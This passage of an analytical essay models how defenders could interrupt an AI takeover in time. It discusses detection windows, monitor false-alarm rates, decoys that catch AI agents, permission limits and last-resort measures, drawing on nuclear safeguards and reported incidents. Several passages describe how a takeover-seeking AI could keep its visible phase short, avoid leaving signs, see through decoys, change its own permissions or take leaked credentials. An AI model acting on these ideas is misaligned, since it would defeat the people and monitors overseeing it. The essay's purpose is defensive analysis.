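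Extra thought can't always replace missing information, though. To choose a plan with a short visible phase, the AI has to know which of its steps people could detect. Suppose it believes the first sign of its plan comes 9 days before the end, but defenders actually have a 0.5 chance of noticing something 14 days before the end. P_I is then 0.5 instead of zero. The AI might not discover its mistake by thinking harder, and testing the defenders could give it away.

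Byrnes lists speed as one of several ways AI could surpass people, along with larger size, stronger motivation and the ability to copy itself. For P_I, judgement seems to matter more than speed, because a well-chosen plan can remove all the useful signs at once, while faster thinking removes only the signs that leave little time to spare. But an AI would probably have both.

### Do defenders with AI gain as much?

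Defenders can use AI to think faster too, which is one of AI Impacts' objections to its own argument. How much they gain depends on how they spend their 10 days. In the first column below, as in the earlier example, they spend 6 days recognising the attack and working out who is behind it. In the second, they spend most of the time finding someone with authority and getting everyone to agree. In both cases the AI attacker has saved 3 days between the second and third signs, so the signs appear with 17, 9 and 5 days left.

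| | Slow to analyse | Slow to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising and attributing the attack | 6 days | 2 days |
| Finding authority and agreeing | 2 days | 6 days |
| Carrying out the response | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total without AI | 10 days | 10 days |
| Total if AI makes the analysis instant | 4 days | 8 days |
| P_I without AI | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| P_I with AI | 0.965 | 0.65 |

Defenders who are slow to analyse gain more from AI than the attacker did, while those who are slow to agree only recover what they had lost. Ordinary companies with an intruder in their network are mostly like the first group, since noticing the intruder is their slowest step. Governments and AI developers facing a takeover might be more like the second. For example, OpenAI traced the alert of 27 June to its own agents and let them continue, so instant analysis would only have led it to make that decision sooner.

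MacAskill's paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the term "asymmetric acceleration" for technology speeding up while people don't. If the past century's events had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one they reached. According to the paper, superintelligent advisers could help a lot, but the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would probably still limit important decisions.

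Using defensive AI might add its own delays. The basic asymmetry in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, is that defensive AI has to obey the law while hostile AI can break it. A defender might have to wait for a court order while the attacker acts without one. The post recommends several overlapping layers of defence, but warns that an AI that wins in a single area sufficient for takeover could then break the other layers. It considers the balance between attack and defence uncertain.

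Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. He expects that powerful AI systems with good intentions would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because attacking may be easier than defending and partly because people wouldn't trust the good ones enough to let them act. That distrust is reasonable while people can't tell the two kinds apart, but it may make them less willing to delegate defence to AI when they most need it to be fast.

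These arguments tend to leave out an advantage the defenders have, which is that they need to detect only one sign in time, while the AI must finish every step on its critical path. An AI that slows down to avoid leaving signs also loses some of the benefit of its speed.

In the second column, however, the defenders have only one day to spare at the second sign. If the AI saves one more day after that sign, P_I drops back to 0.30. By then the defenders have no analysis left to speed up, so they would have to agree or act faster.

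## How can defenders gain time?

Defenders can notice a plan earlier, respond to it faster, or make the steps they can see take longer. In the example whose signs appear 20, 12 and 5 days before completion, defenders who need 10 days have a probability of interruption (P_I) of 0.65. Here is what one change of each kind does:

| Change | Signs that count | P_I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 and 12 days left | 0.65 |
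| Earlier: one more sign, 30 days before the end, with a 0.3 chance of detection | 30, 20 and 12 days left | 0.755 |
| Faster: defenders need 4 days instead of 10 | All three | 0.965 |
| Longer: the last step takes 6 more days | All three | 0.965 |

In this example, defenders gain as much by cutting six days from the time they need as by delaying the end of the plan by six days, so they could choose whichever is easier. The extra sign helps less because they would probably miss it.

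### Making the plan take longer

The IAEA also inspects civilian nuclear sites, to check that no state is taking material for a bomb. It estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon, and then sets a goal for how soon inspectors should notice. The IAEA's safeguards glossary of 2001 gives both figures:

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for noticing |
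|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Every detection goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time listed beside it. Inspectors who only just met the goal would therefore discover a theft when the parts were finished or nearly finished, with no time left to respond. If they visited once a month and never missed anything, they would discover a theft committed on a random day about 15 days later on average, but a state that stole material the day after a visit would have almost the whole month.

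The conversion times assume a state that has already built and tested everything it needs, and they exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. Real states would probably take longer, but the goals still seem better suited to making a state expect to be caught than to catching it in time.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers tried to make any Iranian attempt to build a bomb take longer. American officials estimated that Iran could make enough weapon material for one bomb in two or three months, and the deal aimed to raise this breakout time to at least a year. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10 tonnes to 300 kilograms. If governments needed six months to agree on a response, they would have been at least three months late before the deal and had at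 least six months to spare under it, even though inspectors and diplomats worked no faster.

Critics objected that breakout time covers only the sites inspectors know about. Iran had built both of its enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, in secret, and outsiders exposed them in 2002 and 2009. At a third secret plant, the year of breakout time would have passed undetected, leaving nobody time to respond. The IAEA's 2022 glossary also allows for this, since its example of a path to a bomb ends at an undeclared site. To address the problem, the deal had inspectors monitor the supply of uranium and centrifuge parts and gave them access to a suspicious site within 24 days. That made a secret plant harder to build but couldn't rule one out.

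The extra time lasted only as long as the limits did. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By early 2023, a senior American defence official put the breakout time at about 12 days, compared with the year the deal had aimed for. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Just before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Iran then restricted inspections, and at the start of 2026 inspectors still hadn't been able to check where that uranium was. Governments had years of warning as the breakout time shrank, but after the bombing nobody outside Iran could calculate it with any confidence.

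An AI's equivalent of the uranium stock is whatever it could use immediately, such as access that nobody has withdrawn or computers it already controls. Taking these away would force it to acquire them again, perhaps where defenders could see it. The comparison is weaker for the AI itself, because software is much easier to copy and hide than centrifuges.

### Acting faster

Defenders can respond faster by deciding in advance what will trigger a response and letting a machine carry it out. In the Flash Crash of 2010, the main futures contract on American shares lost more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds, which let the price recover. People could not have confirmed that something was wrong so quickly, let alone agreed on what to do.

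The pause covered only that one contract. Some individual shares kept falling, a few to a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators added five-minute pauses for individual shares the following month. But on 24 August 2015, these pauses halted trading nearly 1,300 times and made it hard to work out what some funds were worth.

False nuclear alarms show why people sometimes want a slower response. During an American false alarm in November 1979, officers had time to check the satellites and radars, which showed nothing. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles had been launched. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning.

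It's uncertain how close either alarm came to causing a war. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for the ground radars. But a system that fired automatically on the satellites' report would have started a war. The main difference from the futures market is how much harm a mistake can do. An unnecessary pause delays trading by five seconds, while a launched missile can't be taken back. Automatic responses therefore make most sense when a mistaken one would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

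Even small responses add up if there are enough false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million AI agent sessions a day, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the harmless ones. That gives about 100 false alarms a day. If each alarm takes a person half an hour to check, the company needs 50 hours of checking a day, or about seven people working eight-hour shifts.

If each alarm pauses only the session that caused it, the company interrupts 100 sessions out of a million, which hardly matters. If each alarm stops every session for half an hour, the whole service is down about two thirds of the time, and staff would soon switch the monitor off or raise its threshold.

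The people checking the alarms have a harder job than these figures suggest. If one session in ten million is a real attack, a monitor that caught every attack would flag one every ten days, among about 1,000 false alarms. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue in June had far fewer alerts, but experience of false alarms still encourages people to dismiss alerts without checking them.

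Nuclear inspectors can tolerate a much higher false-alarm rate than people monitoring AI systems can. The IAEA usually sets the false-alarm probability for statistical checks on nuclear material at 5 per cent or less, which is manageable for a few hundred checks. At 5 per cent, monitoring a million AI sessions a day would produce 50,000 false alarms daily.

A second monitor could help. If it also wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of sessions, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, both will flag the same harmless session about once in 100 days. The company could then pause a session when one monitor flags it and stop the whole service only when both do. But fewer attacks would trigger a full stop, because two independent monitors that each catch 90 per cent of attacks will both catch only 81 per cent of them. And if the second monitor also flags half of the harmless sessions that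 the first one flags, there will still be 50 joint false alarms a day.

### Seeing the plan earlier

Developers can see records of their own systems that nobody else can, but outsiders might pick up signs that a developer misses or ignores. *Signals in the Noise* proposes a monitoring body, independent of AI developers, that would work mainly from public information. From published research and 14 interviews with experts, its five authors (Bollinger and colleagues) drew up a list of 12 traces that an AI outside human control might leave. They give priority to three kinds of evidence:

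- conversations that users publish, in which an AI deceives or schemes
- unexpected connections to outside computers, or signs that an AI is copying itself
- differences between what an AI tells its operators and what it does

Only two of the 12 traces, published conversations and an AI doing far more than its task requires, rate high for both feasibility and usefulness. Evidence that an AI is copying itself would be very useful, but outsiders could rarely get it without a regulator's powers. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence by itself. They published in June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, and had no confirmed case to test their list against.

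Slow and uncertain monitoring can still be useful if it starts early enough. Suppose the extra sign in the first table comes from outside monitors, who take 15 days to notice it and convince the defenders. The defenders then have 15 of the 30 days left and need 10, so they can still respond in time. The same delay would make the signs at 20 and 12 days useless.

Defenders can also create signs by planting decoys, such as fake passwords that nobody has an honest reason to touch. Ordinary work rarely sets these off, so they cause few false alarms. According to *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3, AI models fell for the decoys 78.5 per cent of the time and human attackers 37 per cent. If an attacker came across three decoys and its choices were independent, an AI would avoid all three 1 per cent of the time and a human 25 per cent. But an AI that avoided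 one decoy would probably be better than average at avoiding the others, so 1 per cent is probably too low.

The figures come from a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3, in which 21 models answered 174 written questions. Each question gave the model a mix of harmless details, real weaknesses and planted bait from a computer system, and the model marked what it would attack. No model attacked a live system. The 47 humans had taken part in an earlier study by other researchers, so the two groups weren't tested side by side. Horizon3 sells security testing and has a commercial interest in the result.

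The models often recognised the traps. When a model wrote that something looked like a trap, it attacked anyway 73 per cent of the time, and models that noticed more traps were no better at avoiding them, perhaps because getting caught had no consequences. An AI attempting a takeover would have much more to lose and might act on its suspicions. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that Horizon3's own chief executive thinks a capable attacker may still recognise decoys.

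Decoys didn't draw the models away from real targets in Horizon3's study, though they had done so with humans. They set off alarms but didn't delay the models. The security company Tracebit got a different result by setting more elaborate traps, including false documents and slow services, for AI agents in a working test system. In *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), agents achieved at least one goal in 70 of 71 runs without the extra traps and in 13 of 70 with all of them.

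The most capable model seems to have been the hardest to stop. The traps lengthened the average run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 9 minutes to 81, but it still achieved a goal in 8 of 10 runs. Some of the extra time came after it had already succeeded, so the traps gave defenders less than 72 minutes. The delay is clearer for another model, GLM 5.3, which took 31 minutes to achieve its first goal with a single trap, compared with 4 without it, and still succeeded every time. Those 27 minutes would be enough for defenders who can act in 20 minutes, but would not help those who need 28 hours, as the Dutch institute did in September.

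Decoys might work best when they trigger an automatic response. Booz Allen, a consultancy, reports that combining them with response controls cut attackers' success by more than 95 per cent in two-hour tests. All these results come from companies' own tests, in which the attackers had no warning of the decoys. Tracebit expects developers to train new models on such research before long, and says it has already found more capable models harder to deceive.

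### Refusing access beforehand

A system that refuses a request prevents that step, so defenders don't have to respond faster than the attacker. In a case Microsoft published on 5 November 2026, an AI agent searched public code for leaked credentials, and five minutes after starting it was taking secrets from a cloud service that stores them. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) adds that when some of the agent's requests failed, it corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later. A security team that met a five-minute target for answering alerts could still have started investigating after the secrets were gone.

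Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure comes from one case Microsoft observed and is not an average. Other intrusions with the same kind of tool took longer. The FBI reported that some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, which is still faster than most of the institutions examined earlier could respond.

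Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argues that the system holding the information should enforce the limits on access. If a supplier's account is entitled to one customer's drawings and is used to request another's, the system can refuse without knowing whether the supplier made a mistake, lost its password or was using an AI agent. Defenders therefore don't have to recognise an attack or identify who is behind it before the request is blocked. They can investigate the refused request afterwards, however long that takes.

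The weak point is deciding what to refuse. In Microsoft's case, the credentials were genuine, so the cloud service treated the agent as an authorised user. Narrower permissions would have limited what it could take, and cancelling the leaked credentials would have blocked it, but somebody had to make one of these changes before the agent arrived.

Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attack on a company's cloud system. The intruder used one stolen identity to explore the system for about 15.5 hours and another to try more than 100 times in about seven minutes to delete storage accounts. Locks the company had set beforehand blocked some of the deletions, but most of the targeted accounts were lost. If the exploring came first, defenders had about 15.5 hours to notice the intruder but only about seven minutes to stop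 the deletions, and the locks were the only defence fast enough to work in that time.

This method blocks only the takeover steps that somebody thought to forbid. It fails if an AI gains the power to change the permissions, as OpenAI's agents did with one internal service in July. It also fails if people grant the access willingly, as governments do in *AI 2027* when they waive their own regulations. Permissions are easy to withhold at the start but become hard to withdraw once people depend on the AI.

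### What a last resort would cost

If all of this failed and an AI had spread around the world, defenders would need a response with global reach. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing another AI to fight the first. Vermeer assumes that the government already knows the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat, so detection is over before any of these responses begins.

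A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Defenders would have to stagger them, because the atmosphere needs an unknown time to recover after each one. Buildings might shield the computers that matter most, and the damage to power grids could cripple the effort to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers would probably see the explosions as the start of an attack on them and might retaliate.

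Shutting down the internet would stop an AI from spreading and from coordinating its copies, but it wouldn't remove the copies already running. The most practical target may be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers store this information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites in many countries. A shutdown would also cut connections that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on, and defenders would have to organise the rest of their response without the internet.

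Vermeer thinks that AI tools are relatively more likely to work, although they are highly speculative. One kind would spread through computers and use up the capacity the hostile AI needs. Another would hunt the hostile AI and delete it. The hunter would have large data centres, while the hostile AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But tight human control might constrain the hunter too much for it to win, and without that control it might become a second rogue AI. Defenders would also have to build the hunter beforehand, or take longer to respond while they built it.

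Vermeer doesn't estimate how long any of the three measures would take to take effect once ordered, and doubts that any would work reliably. He leaves out smaller measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, but says they would probably be better wherever defenders can identify the targets. Defenders can do that only while the AI is in a few known places, so a day gained before it spreads may help more than a day gained afterwards. Vermeer also recommends that governments agree on their plans before a crisis, which would let them act together across several countries without first having to negotiate.
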